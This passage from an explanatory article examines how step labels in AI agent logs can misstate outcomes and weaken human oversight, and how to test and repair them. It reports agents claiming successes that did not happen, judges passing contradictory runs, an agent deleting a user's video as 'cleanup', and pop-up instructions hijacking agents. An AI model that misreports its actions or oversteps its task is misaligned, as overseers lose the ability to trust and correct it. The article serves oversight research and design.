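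Participants also differed in how much they wanted to check. Several went straight to the final answer, and several looked further only if something in the output seemed unlikely. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it." Some of these errors also matter little to the user. Another participant got five of the six relevant recipes, noticed that one was missing and considered five good enough.

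For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three kinds of summary by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions as connected boxes. A short text gave the answer and its justification, with underlined phrases that opened screenshots. The third, which they call a specification, was a checklist of requirements for the answer and a list of assumptions the agent had made. For the aquarium, one assumption might be that the family doesn't live in Washington state, where residents pay a different price.

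Participants used each kind of summary for three finished runs, two of which had produced a wrong answer. They could also open the full trace.

| Summary | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on right answers | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 427 seconds |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% | 294 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 542 seconds |

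The percentages in the first column correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgments out of 23, so the large gap between the flowchart and the checklist is a difference of six judgments. Each kind of summary also had its own tasks, and the flowchart's may have been harder. For some tasks, "insufficient information" also counted as a correct judgment, which makes the scores harder to compare.

Half of the participants defended accepting a wrong answer at least once by calling the process reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". Another thought they could have followed a similar process themselves.

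A list of typical-purpose labels nearly always makes sense as a sequence, because each label describes what a competent agent would normally have achieved at that point. This remains true when a step fails but keeps its usual label. Readers who check whether the sequence makes sense can therefore find a missing step, but not a failed one that is listed as if it had succeeded. One participant, for example, noticed that the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had a child.

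The participants seemed to know where the evidence was. The eight who ranked the four displays for error checking put the full Magentic-UI trace first, with an average rank of 2.00. For general preference, though, the participants ranked it last, at 3.00. Software presumably has step labels because people prefer not to use the full trace.

### More confident and no more accurate

The third study tested whether a better display could solve this. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared the original interface with a new one that added requirements, assumptions, highlighted passages and links between them. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown and a red cross if something contradicted it. Twelve new participants judged four answers in each interface, half of them wrong. They had about five minutes per answer and could use a browser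 without restriction. They then rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

Accuracy was 73% with the original interface and 77% with the new one. That is a difference of two judgments out of 48, and the published averages make it possible to work out which ones. The counts in the first two rows below come from that calculation:

| | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
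| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

Participants using the new interface caught the same number of wrong answers somewhat faster. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from answers that were right to begin with.

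The confidence ratings are more worrying. With the original interface, participants were noticeably less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one. That difference matters because someone who feels unsure may look again before they pay for something or delete it. With the new interface, participants were about equally confident in both cases.

The rise from 3.64 to 4.82 is based on 11 judgments in each interface, several of which probably came from the same people. The effect is large, at 0.85 standard deviations, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 1.88, so the true effect might be tiny.

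Still, there is an obvious candidate for the cause. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the ticks by hand and followed the agent's trace rather than the facts. If the trace claimed that the agent had met a requirement and it hadn't, the requirement still got a green tick. They suspect that these ticks contributed to the false confidence. The same would happen with step labels if software took "Updated delivery address" as evidence that the step had succeeded and put a tick beside it. The reader would see two signs of success and might not realise that both came from the same mistake. (Status marks based on other evidence are a different matter.)

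The three studies involved only 28 different people, all from one employer, and eight of them took part in both the first and second studies. The studies tested only one agent system, Magentic-UI, mostly on questions with one right answer. The errors were of many kinds, including poor sources, estimated prices and pages the agent never opened, so these percentages don't measure how often people overlook a wrong step label.

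In everyday use, people probably catch fewer errors than this. The participants knew they were there to judge the answers, and in the third study many used the browser to do the task themselves. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in ordinary life, particularly when little was at stake. In addition, at least half of the answers in the second and third studies were wrong, which would make people suspicious after a while. Someone whose agent is right nine times out of ten has much less reason to doubt its answers.

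### Taking part while the agent works

All of this concerns people who review a finished run or, in the first study, return to it between other tasks. People who watch the agent as it works might notice the mismatch more often, because they can see the form come back with a message before they see any label for that step.

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. The strategies differed in how the person and the agent divided the work and in how closely the person was involved. The strategy more reliably affected how many problematic actions participants were exposed to than whether they managed to correct one that had become visible. Plan-based strategies, for example, were associated with fewer problematic actions, but participants who used them weren't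 correspondingly better at stepping in.

Chen and colleagues found that whether people stepped in depended partly on whether they recognised a risky moment as one that called for their judgment. A pause button isn't enough if nothing suggests when to press it. A usual-purpose label makes such moments particularly hard to recognise. If the agent clicks Save and the shop rejects the form, but the interface shows "Updated delivery address", the step looks like routine progress, and the user has at most a few seconds before the next one begins. Applying their finding to labels is an inference, because a mislabelled action isn't necessarily problematic, or vice versa.

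Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, describe Pista, a spreadsheet agent that divides its work into separate actions that users can inspect and change as they happen. After a preliminary study with eight people, they had 16 people use both Pista and an ordinary agent. With Pista, users found errors that Sabouri and colleagues think a review at the end would not have revealed. Users also understood the task better and felt that the result was partly their own.

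Sabouri and colleagues conclude that people need to take part in decisions as the agent makes them, and that improving the review afterwards won't solve the problem. That may be right for a spreadsheet, where a wrong formula in one cell can affect everything calculated from it and the finished sheet may look normal. It's harder to apply elsewhere. In the first Magentic-UI study, eight of the 12 participants wanted to leave the agent running while they did something else, largely because it was slow. They couldn't do that if the agent needed their attention at every step. Taking part is also impossible once a run has ended. Someone who looks through an activity history, or a support worker who opens a customer's recording, has only the labels and whatever the software kept beneath them.

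Taking part also helps because the user sees the page before reading the label. Someone who has just seen "Enter a postcode" will find "Updated delivery address" plainly wrong, while someone who sees the label first has to look for a reason to doubt it.

### When people do check

People do not accept everything they read. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise software agents. They restricted what an agent could do before it started, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the result. Much of this was meant to prevent errors rather than find them afterwards. Code reviewers also seem to notice some empty claims. Gong and colleagues found that reviewers accepted very few of the GitHub Copilot pull requests whose descriptions strongly mismatched the changes.

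Unlike the person with the delivery address, developers know what a correct result looks like, can run the code, have tools that show which lines changed, and expect to review work as part of their job. The Magentic-UI participants found errors by comparing the agent's route with the one they would have taken themselves, which only people who know the task can do.

People also adjust their attention to the situation. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners and the permissions they give to agents, describes oversight that varies with risk, task complexity, trust and time pressure. One practitioner had become more careful after reading "horror stories" about agents. Adjusting attention this way is reasonable, because many step labels describe opening a menu or scrolling down a page, where a wrong label does no harm. Sending an invoice or deleting the original photos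 deserves more care, and most people would probably give it more.

But the same practitioners tended to step back as they grew more confident in the agent, and with typical-purpose labels confidence can grow without good reason. Suppose a labeller always reports success and 98% of steps do succeed. A reader who carefully checks ten steps has about an 82% chance (0.98^10) of finding all ten labels right, and would have to check about 35 steps to have an even chance of finding a failure. Until they find one, they can't distinguish this labeller from one that looked at every page. So even a conscientious reader could come to trust these labels after several weeks of checking, and then check fewer of them.

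People also look again when a result seems odd. Several Magentic-UI participants checked the trace only when the output seemed wrong. This can work well for an agent that answers questions, because the output is in front of them. When an agent acts on someone's behalf, the odd result may appear days later and somewhere else. In run B, the parcel would never arrive at Mill Lane. The customer would then go back to the history, find "Updated delivery address" with the right date beside it, and complain to the shop that it ignored the change.

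## How can you test whether a labeller describes this run?

The customer in run B has only one log and one label, but the team that builds the labeller can produce other runs. The team can apply the defining test by making the run go differently, labelling it again and comparing the two labels.

Khatib and colleagues did this with programs, and their method needs only a few changes to work on action logs. Software testers call the general idea metamorphic testing. They change the input in a known way and check whether the output changes as it should. This helps when nobody can define a single correct output. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) applies the idea to agents by checking whether two descriptions of the same task lead to the same final state.

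Nobody seems to have published such a test for step labels. The closest is *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026), which tests model judges on 300 faulty runs of a simulated customer-support desk and the correct runs they came from.

### Five versions of each run

The team starts with logs whose outcomes it knows. The software's stored data is better evidence of an outcome than the screen. Pillai, Nayak and Chen (2026) point out in *Desktop-Delta Bench* that a saved file and an unsaved one may differ on screen by a single character in the title bar. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a coded check of the application's state agreed with people on 113 of 120 finished tasks, while a model judge agreed with them on 95. To know the purpose as well, the team needs recordings from people who were given an instruction or wrote down beforehand what they wanted to do.

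It then makes or records four variants of each log:

| Version | What happens | What the label should convey |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The shop stores the new address | The address changed |
| Failure | The shop rejects the form | Nothing changed, because the shop rejected the form |
| Redundant | The shop already had this address | Nothing changed, because the address was already there |
| Other end | The person looks up the delivery charge and restores the old address | The person was checking a price |
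| Control | The shop stores the new address and displays an advertisement | The same as for the original |

A harder control would show a warning that the customer's card expires next month. The warning looks like a problem but has nothing to do with the address.

Before labelling anything, the team should compare what the labeller receives for the original and for each variant. If the two inputs are identical, the label can't depend on the difference, so the team knows the result without running the labeller. These pairs still belong in the test because the label misleads the reader whatever the cause, but the team should count them separately because the labeller lacked the evidence to tell the two apart. The other pairs show whether the labeller used the evidence it had.

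Someone who hasn't seen any labels should decide which pairs are valid, or the team may be tempted to drop the awkward ones. In *SSCBench* (2026), a set of fault tests for agents, reviewers judge without knowing how the agents did whether the evidence visible to the agent is sufficient.

### Variants that could really have happened

The quickest way to create a failed step is to replace the page after the click with an error page, but if the rest of the log is unchanged, later entries may contradict the error. For example, the basket may show a delivery to Mill Lane two entries later. If a labeller then writes "Updated delivery address", it may have ignored the error or given more weight to the basket, and the team can't tell which. A labeller that reports a rejected form may only have reacted to the contradiction, which real logs would rarely contain.

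It's better to cause the failure by changing one thing and replaying the actions. Mohammadi changed one of the agent's calls and replayed them all in a fresh copy of the support desk, so a lookup of an invented product failed by itself. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable VLM Judges*, change one thing in a simple grid world, repeat the same moves and use the simulator to confirm that the run now fails.

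*WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) places a proxy (a program that relays traffic) between the browser and the website. The proxy can return a server error for a chosen request or delay it by ten seconds, and the agent continues from the page it receives. If the proxy replaces the shop's response to a form after the shop has stored the new address, the log shows an error even though the address has changed. The team should therefore check the stored address after every variant, including those meant to fail.

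Variants in which the step is redundant are easier to make, because the team can store Mill Lane beforehand and repeat the same actions. For variants in which the step serves a different purpose, a person needs a different instruction, such as finding out the delivery charge, and should begin with the same actions as in the original run.

Even replayed variants can contain clues that real runs wouldn't. In 75 of Mohammadi's faulty runs, the agent refunded the wrong amount but stated the correct amount in its reply. When a language model ran the same desk, it stated the amount it had actually refunded in all 20 replies about refunds. A judge that reads the steps could notice the mismatch in the artificial runs without knowing the refund rules.

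For this reason, the team should add some natural failures. Mohammadi's automatic checks found 13 faulty runs among 60 by the language model, all of which had stopped too early. A judge that had caught 44 of 50 artificial early stops caught only 6 of these 13. The seven it missed ended with a reply that read like a solution, which the artificial ones never did. Thirteen runs are few, and the same model acted as agent and judge, but the gap is large enough to suggest that testing with only artificial failures gives optimistic results.

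### Labelling and judging

1. Label each original twice and each variant once, in shuffled order and in a fresh session each time. Remove file names and anything else that indicates the version.
2. Show a person the labels for an original and one of its variants, in random order. The person doesn't know which variant it is or which labeller wrote the labels, and writes down what they would conclude had differed between the two runs.
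3. Show the same person the actual difference. They decide whether the variant's label states it correctly and whether the original's label is right.
4. Have a second person judge some of the pairs independently.

The second label for the original shows how much the wording varies by chance. It can vary considerably even when the software uses settings meant to prevent this. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) ran 432 questions twice through one model under identical conditions. For 34 of the questions, only one of the two answers was correct.

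The person in step 2 should write something down before seeing the actual difference, because it's easy to read a known difference into a vague label. Someone who knows that the shop rejected the form may accept "Submitted delivery address" as a hint of trouble, but an ordinary reader wouldn't.

To pass, the new label must correctly describe the changed run. If the form fails and the label goes from "Updated delivery address" to "Changed shipping address", it still means that the address was changed. "Cancelled address change" is also wrong, because the person didn't cancel anything. Software that compares the old and new labels word by word would count both as successes.

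The originals and controls catch the opposite error, which is reporting a failure that didn't happen. A labeller that wrote "Address form rejected" for every run would report every real failure, but it would also report failures in correct runs. One of Mohammadi's judges, the small model Llama 3.1 8B, flagged 99% of the faulty runs and all 100 correct ones. Another judge received only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. For each of four kinds of fault that didn't change the reply, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, but it flagged the same replies in the correct runs just as often.

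Mohammadi therefore uses a measure called paired discrimination, which is the share of faulty runs that a judge flags minus the share of correct counterparts it flags. It was about zero for the small model, and exactly zero for the other judge on those four kinds of fault. For labels, a pair similarly counts only if the variant's label states the difference and the original's doesn't.

A control includes a harmless change that the original lacks, so it can expose a labeller that does well on failures only because it reports a problem whenever the page looks unfamiliar. But controls alone prove little, since a labeller that always writes the same phrase passes all of them. In the grid world of Zhang, Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 gave the same verdict on every run whether the pictures came separately or in one sheet, because it nearly always answered "failure". It accepted only 6% of the successful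 runs.

### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a team has 60 logs with four variants each and gets these results:

| Variant | Result | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 48 of 60 labels state it | 80% | 68–88% |
| Redundant | 21 of 60 labels state it | 35% | 24–48% |
| Other end | 33 of 60 labels state it | 55% | 42–67% |
| Control | 6 of 60 labels wrongly change | 10% | 5–20% |

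The last column gives Wilson intervals, which suit small samples and shares near 0% or 100%. With *p* for the observed share, *n* for the number of logs and *z* = 1.96, the limits are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

To estimate how many labels would mislead people in real use, the team also needs to know how often each case occurs. Say 10% of real steps fail, 5% are redundant and 5% serve another end:

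| Case | Share of real steps | Labels that miss it | Misleading labels, as a share of all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 10% | 20% | 2.0% |
| Redundant | 5% | 65% | 3.25% |
| Other end | 5% | 45% | 2.25% |
| Total | 20% | | 7.5% |

So about 7.5% of all labels mislead, leaving aside errors on ordinary steps. A labeller that always names the usual purpose misleads in 20%.

Errors on ordinary steps can make many of the labeller's failure reports false. Suppose all six wrong control labels reported a failure that hadn't happened, and the labeller made this error at the same rate on ordinary steps. In 1,000 real steps, it would correctly report 80 of the 100 failures, but it would also report failures on 80 of the 800 ordinary steps, so half of its failure reports would be false. This estimate is likely too pessimistic, because ordinary steps are probably less confusing than controls designed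 to confuse.

Mohammadi's best judge raised no false alarms on 100 correct control runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of runs were faulty, only 55% of its warnings would be right.

The intervals assume that the 60 logs are independent. If they come from only six websites, the real uncertainty is larger. The failures should also vary, because a labeller may recognise only one particular message. In 50 of Mohammadi's faulty runs, the agent's reply ended with one of four invented promises. The best judge flagged one of these promises all 8 times it occurred, but flagged the other three only once in their 42 combined occurrences.

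### Why one overall score isn't enough

In the invented example, if the labeller makes no errors on ordinary steps, it is right on 92.5% of all steps even though it misses 65% of the redundant ones. A labeller that never looks at the outcome would still be right on 80%.

Two labellers with the same overall score can also fail in different ways. One that reported every failure, half of the other ends and no redundant steps would also mislead in 7.5% of cases. It would be better for a user who wants to know whether an order went through, but useless to someone who wants to know when an address last changed. The results by case also show which errors to fix first. In this example, redundant steps are half as common as failures but cause more of the misleading labels.

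Adeniji and colleagues found this problem in a real labeller. Their agents solved arithmetic problems with a calculator that sometimes returned wrong results, and a simple rule marked a run as "verified" if the agent repeated a calculation. The label names the typical purpose of repeating a calculation, which is to check it, but some of the agents that did so were stuck in a loop.

The rule agreed with a human reviewer on 67 of 81 runs, or 82.7%. The reviewer had found verification in only six of them, so a rule that never labelled a run "verified" would have agreed on 75. The published counts imply that the rule labelled 16 runs "verified", four of them correctly. The kappa of 0.29 hints at this problem, but the separate counts show it much more clearly.

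None of these figures measures how much harm a wrong label does. When an agent works from its own earlier text, a team can measure that harm. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) restores the environment to the moment when an agent summarised its work. The next agent then continues four times from the original summary and four times from a version in which neutral filler of similar length replaces the sentence under study. A team could test a wrong step label the same way.

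### A quick check for a single label

A team that can't run the whole test can still pick one label and write down which changes to the log would have changed it.

The template from the address example would have produced a different label only if the person had clicked something other than Save. The label therefore depends only on the operation, although it's worded as an outcome. A labeller that uses the next page might also have produced a different label if that page had asked for a postcode. Its label can then reflect a failure, but not that the address was already on file. To reflect that, the label would have to change when, for example, the form opens with Mill Lane already in it.

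The next check is whether the labeller receives the entry that someone says would have changed the label. For "Turned on Wi-Fi", they may sensibly say that the label would have been different if the switch had already been on. But if the software takes its screenshot after the tap, the label can't depend on the switch's earlier state. If nobody can think of an entry that would have changed the label, it probably names a typical purpose.

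A test has to show how the labeller actually works. If it uses a template, you can read the rule. If it is a language model, you can edit the entry in question and label the log again to see whether the label changes, which takes a minute or two. Asking the model why it chose a label is less reliable, because its explanation may not match how it produced the label. The editing test is only a quick check, since the edited entry may contradict the rest of the log, and it doesn't give an error rate.

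### Using a model as the judge

Sixty logs with four variants each make 240 pairs to compare, and a team may want to repeat the test for every new version of its labeller. Khatib and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that a model could replace their human raters, because the question has a yes-or-no answer and the raters nearly always agreed.

The judge may share the labeller's expectations. If one model is likely to write "Updated delivery address", the phrase will probably seem right to another. Agreement bias, which Andrade and colleagues found in models that judge whole runs, also makes the judge more likely to accept the label. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), which compares verified runs by research agents with versions containing a known failure, found that current judges remain limited in assessing reasoning, tool use and final reports.

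Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, used paired runs to test six models as judges of agents that work with medical records. The judges did worst when the agent reported a value that contradicted the record, flagging only 49% of these faults. This kind of fault resembles a label that contradicts its log. In 9 of 40 explanations that Ghafouri reviewed, the judge acknowledged the contradiction and still passed the run. Showing the judges the agent's reasoning lowered paired discrimination on these faults by 0.18, so a judge of labels should probably not see the labeller's reasoning.

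Adding more judges helped little because they tended to miss the same faults. The best single model had a paired discrimination of 0.81 across all faults, and all six together reached about 0.85. A rule-based checker with access to the full record made different errors. It caught 71% of the faults and a majority of the judges caught 87%, but the checker and the majority combined caught 97%.

The paired test makes the judge's task easier because the team already knows what changed. The judge model needs only the label and a question such as "Would a reader of this label know that the shop rejected the form?" It doesn't have to work out from screenshots what happened, which models still do poorly. The best model that Pillai and colleagues tested put three screenshots from the same recording in the right order only 65.1% of the time.

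The question should be that specific. In one of Mohammadi's runs, the agent claimed in its reply to have cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the run. A judge told to check each step found all six correct and passed the run with a confidence of 0.92.

People should then check a sample of the model's decisions for each case, including the labels it accepted. *EVIDENT* (2026) had three people review 27 runs in which a model judge had found a "hallucinated success", and all three agreed with it on 25. This supports the judge's positive findings but, as *EVIDENT* acknowledges, doesn't show how many such runs the judge missed.

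### Purposes that only the user can confirm

Some pairs have the same log and differ only in what the person wanted. For example, two travellers might pick the same flight, one for its price and the other for its departure time. These pairs shouldn't count towards the score for other ends.

They're still useful for testing whether a labeller makes claims the evidence doesn't support. A good label for both runs is "Selected the 9:40 flight". "Selected the cheapest flight" is acceptable if it only describes the flight. "Chose the flight for its low price" is wrong for one traveller and a lucky guess for the other, so the team should count that label as an error in both runs.

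For logs from real use, the team has to ask the person, preferably on the same day. It should ask an open question, such as "What were you doing here?", before showing the label. Someone who sees "Updated delivery address" first may well agree with it, even if they only wanted to know what delivery would cost.

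## How can a label be made to report what happened?

A labeller that fails these tests often lacks evidence of what happened, which better instructions can't supply. The first step is therefore to fix when the software writes the label and what information it gives the labeller then.

### Waiting for the result

The software should treat an agent's advance description of an action as a request for approval. Once the action is done, the software should write the step label from the screens before and after it.

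In *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu et al., 2025), one model writes a short statement of what the agent did and what changed at each step, and another compares these statements across several attempts at the same task to pick the best attempt. For a click, the first model receives the action and the screenshots from before and after it, with the pointer's position marked in the first screenshot and an enlarged view of the area around that position from the second. The enlargement is meant to reveal failures the agent missed, such as a click on Save that didn't work. The prompt also tells the model not to assume success without clear evidence.

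The software takes the second screenshot three seconds after the action, because some pages respond slowly. That would be long enough for run B, where the rejected form came back after one second, but not for the invoice, whose "Sent" page appeared 11 seconds after the first click. A labeller would report that the first click did nothing, although that click may have sent the invoice. So the software also needs a way to revise a label when a later entry shows the outcome.

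Choosing among ten attempts in this way raised the success rate of an agent based on GPT-5 Mini from 49.8% to 60.2% on OSWorld. Choosing with WebJudge, which scores each attempt separately, raised it to only 50.4%. The descriptions may explain only part of the improvement, because the new method also compares the attempts side by side.

### What the off-task-action study measured

*When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of such descriptions. It introduces a guardrail that checks each action before an agent carries it out and sends back any that don't serve the user's task, such as following instructions in a pop-up. To judge an action, the guardrail has to know what has happened so far.

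After each action, a model receives the action and the screens before and after it, and writes a concise description of the action and "the meaningful changes observed". These descriptions replace the screenshots in the guardrail's history. The published prompt doesn't mention the user's task.

Ning and colleagues compared three kinds of history on 566 steps, 242 of which human annotators had judged off-task. The guardrail, which used GPT-5.1 Thinking, did worst when the history contained only the actions. Adding screenshots helped, but adding the descriptions instead helped more. The guardrail took 18 seconds per step with screenshots and 11 with descriptions. Each screenshot used more than 1,000 tokens, compared with 41 for a description.

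A sentence was more useful than the screenshots it came from because the model that wrote it had to compare only two screens, while a guardrail given raw screenshots has to make sense of the whole run at once.

Ning and colleagues estimate that describing a step costs $0.0030 with GPT-5.1 and $0.0006 with the smaller GPT-5 mini, or about 17 and 3 cents for a run of 55 steps. The guardrail's F1 was 79.9 with GPT-5.1 writing the descriptions and 80.5 with GPT-5 mini, so the smaller model did no measurable harm. The agent doesn't have to wait for the descriptions, because the model writes each one while the agent keeps working.

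None of this shows that the descriptions report failures correctly. The study counts an unsuccessful action as on-task if it is a genuine attempt, so a description that wrongly presented run B as a successful update would not change the right verdict on that step. An annotator had also removed uninformative steps, such as waiting or clicking on an empty area, where a labeller that describes every action as successful would probably do badly. The study is good evidence that labelling after the action is practical and useful to another model, but it doesn't measure how accurate the labels are for people.

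### Separate fields for separate claims

Even if the interface shows only one phrase per step, the software can store the operation, the outcome and the purpose separately. For run B, the record might be:

```
operation   typed "12 Mill Lane", clicked "Save"
outcome     shop returned the form with "Enter a postcode"
purpose     have parcels go to Mill Lane (inferred)
```

The labeller can take the operation from the log and find the outcome by comparing the screens. The purpose may come from the user's instruction or from a guess, and the record should show which. If neither the instruction nor the log makes one purpose more likely than the others, the labeller should leave the purpose field empty. Keeping the purpose in its own field also makes guesses easy to remove, as Cohen and colleagues do with their model's speculation about intent.

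Keeping the operation separate from the purpose matters most when an agent does something harmful for a reason that sounds harmless. In one case Ning and colleagues constructed, the user wants a video's subtitles in a separate file. The agent extracts them, decides that nobody needs the original any more and deletes it as part of a "workspace cleanup". The label "Cleaned up workspace" would fairly describe the agent's purpose, but the user needs to see "Deleted video.mp4".

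A label that names the operation doesn't report its outcome, however. *MemGUI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, has a model describe each step from the task, the logged action and the screens before and after it, but tells the model to analyse only the screen before the action. The resulting descriptions, such as "Clicked the 'Settings' button", are fine as descriptions of operations. The benchmark also tells the model that two identical screens mean the action was the last one in the task. A tap that missed would also leave the screen unchanged, so the model might mistake it for the end of the run.

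### A ladder of verbs

The verb determines how much evidence a label needs. For the address form, the wordings could run from the weakest claim to the strongest:

| Wording | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Clicked Save | A log entry that names the element the click landed on |
| Tried to save the address | The click on Save, and a sign that the shop didn't accept the address |
| Saved the address | The click on Save, and the shop's confirmation |
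| Updated the address | The confirmation, and a different address on file beforehand |
| Updated the address to have parcels sent to Mill Lane | All of this, and the person's own statement of what they wanted |

The log entry for the weakest claim should come from the browser or the operating system, because an agent's description only shows which button it meant to click.

"Tried to" suggests that a step failed. If a colleague says "I tried to call the bank", you assume they didn't get through. The phrase suits run B, where the failure is on the screen, but using it for every step with an unknown outcome would suggest failures that never happened.

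"Saved" is useful because it implies less than "updated". It fits run C, where the shop confirmed an address it already had. Many everyday labels have a similar alternative that needs less evidence, such as "Searched for emails from X" instead of "Deleted emails from X", or "Wi-Fi is on" instead of "Turned on Wi-Fi".

People make a similar shift in describing their own actions, without being prompted. The psychologists Robin Vallacher and Daniel Wegner described this in 1987 as part of their action identification theory. An act can be described by how a person does it or, at a higher level, by why they do it or what effect it has. According to the theory, people prefer higher-level descriptions while things go well and move to lower-level ones when they don't. Someone at a keyboard is "writing to a friend" until a key sticks, and then they are "trying to get the E to work".

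A labeller can follow the same rule by using the highest-level description that the evidence supports and moving to a lower-level one when something goes wrong. Typical-purpose labels break this rule because they stay at the high level after a failure. This may be part of why they mislead, since readers used to other people's accounts could take "Updated delivery address" as a sign that nothing went wrong. This is a guess, and the theory is about how people see their own actions. People can also feel when their own action goes wrong, whereas a labeller moves to a lower level only if its input includes the failure.

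*The Emergence of Action*, a 1984 experiment, gives a reason to be careful about stating purposes in labels, even when the operations are listed below them. Participants who drank coffee from unwieldy cups, which made them think about the details of drinking, were more easily persuaded than people with normal cups that they drank coffee to seek stimulation, or to avoid it. They then turned the music they were hearing up or down to match. If readers of a log respond in the same way, someone focused on a list of clicks and keystrokes may readily accept whatever purpose the heading gives. Reading a log is very different from drinking coffee, though, and nobody seems to have tested this.

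### When the labeller can't see the outcome

If the screenshot after the click is missing, the labeller can write "Clicked Save; outcome not seen" or just "Clicked Save". The shorter version is enough for opening a menu or scrolling. When a step sends, deletes or pays for something, the labeller should use the longer version so the reader knows that nobody has confirmed the result.

Not seeing a change is also different from knowing that a click failed or changed nothing. *ProBench* (2025), another benchmark for phone agents, has a model compare the screens before and after a click and summarise what the click did. If the two screens are the same, the model must output "Invalid click". This is better than printing the usual phrase, but it can still be wrong, because a tap on "Copy link" may work without changing the screen, and a slow page may look unchanged for several seconds. "No visible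 change" would be accurate in all these cases.

Readers seem to value the distinction. One participant in the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ranked the checklist of requirements first because it showed what the agent could not find. The participant felt the other two summaries conveyed confidence in the result "when there really wasn't any".

### Repairing a template

The template from the address example had one phrase for every outcome. A repaired version needs conditions on the result and a phrase for each:

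```
WHEN the user clicks "Save" on the address form, use the first line that fits:

  a field on the next page has an error  ->  "Address not saved: " + error
  page confirms, old address = new       ->  "Saved the same address again"
  page confirms, old address differs     ->  "Changed delivery address from "

+ old + " to " + new
  page confirms, old address unknown     ->  "Saved delivery address"
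  anything else                          ->  "Clicked Save on the address form;

outcome not seen"
```

The last line matters most because it makes the operation the default, so the label for an unfamiliar page is true, even if it is dull. The original template defaulted to the usual outcome, which might be false for such a page. A team with little time could start with just the first and last lines.

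The first line checks for an error on one of the form's fields, so that an unrelated warning, such as the one about an expiring card, doesn't count as a failed save.

A team has to maintain these conditions for each website. Keeping the old address also raises a privacy concern, because it is personal data that the original template didn't require. A team may reasonably decide not to keep it and accept "Saved delivery address" as the best label available for runs A and C.

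### Repairing a model

A language model that is given the agent's intended action may report seeing it on the screen even when it isn't there. It's safer to have the model describe the changes before giving it the intended action.

Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents*, tried this with agents that use a separate component, the reflector, to check whether each action worked. One agent with an ordinary reflector failed 223 tasks, 61 of them because the reflector's verdict was wrong. In 43 of those 61 cases, the reflector had misread what changed on the screen. In the other 18, it had read the changes correctly but drawn the wrong conclusion.

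Their new reflector works in three steps:

1. Ordinary image-comparison software finds the parts of the screen that changed and draws numbered boxes around them.
2. A model describes the change in each box and sets aside irrelevant ones, such as a clock that moved on. It knows the type and position of the action, such as "click at coordinate (x,y)", but not what the agent wanted to achieve.
3. The model then receives the intended action and decides from the remaining changes whether it succeeded.

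For run B, the second step might produce "The form is still open, and red text has appeared below the last field". The model would write this before being told that the agent meant to save an address, so it would be less likely to wrongly describe the save as successful.

The reflector's accuracy rose by 7.11%. Averaged over four models, the agents' success rate rose by 5.94 percentage points on OSWorld-Verified and by 4.95 on WindowsAgentArena, a similar benchmark for Windows. Tasks took 15.8% and 13.3% longer, respectively. These gains come from the complete design, including the boxes, so they don't show how much withholding the intention contributed.

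*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) withholds more. Its prompt for describing a step includes only the two screenshots, not the goal or the action, and asks for a short phrase about what happened between them. A separate judge later compares these phrases with the goal. Withholding the action goes too far for step labels, because the model has to guess an operation that the log already contains. If the account page replaces the address form, for example, the person may have clicked either Save or Cancel.

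The goal is still useful for deciding what to mention, because a new page can differ from the old one in dozens of ways and most of them don't belong in a label. A labeller can list the changes before seeing the goal, then use the goal to pick the relevant ones. The second pass should only be able to select from the list, or it could add an expected outcome that isn't on it.

A team that trains its own labeller must also make sure that the inputs support the target labels. Cohen and colleagues did this by removing unsupported details from their labels. If a training log ends with the click on Save, its label should be "Clicked Save on the address form", even if the person who recorded it remembers that the address changed. Alternatively, the team can add the missing screenshot and keep the fuller label. The training data also needs failed and redundant steps, because a labeller given only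 successful examples can do well in training without using the later screen. The altered runs from the previous section would work, as long as the team keeps a separate set for testing.

### The four runs again

With the form's original contents and the page after each click, a labeller could write:

| Run | Old label | New label |
|---|---|---|
| A | Updated delivery address | Changed delivery address from 5 Hill Road to 12 Mill Lane |
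| B | Updated delivery address | Address not saved: the shop asked for a postcode |
| C | Updated delivery address | Saved 12 Mill Lane again; it was already the delivery address |
| D | Updated delivery address (twice) | Changed delivery address to 12 Mill Lane, viewed the basket (delivery 14.90), then restored 5 Hill Road |

If the software didn't keep the form's original contents, the best label for both A and C is "Saved delivery address: 12 Mill Lane". It's less informative, but it's accurate whether or not the address changed.

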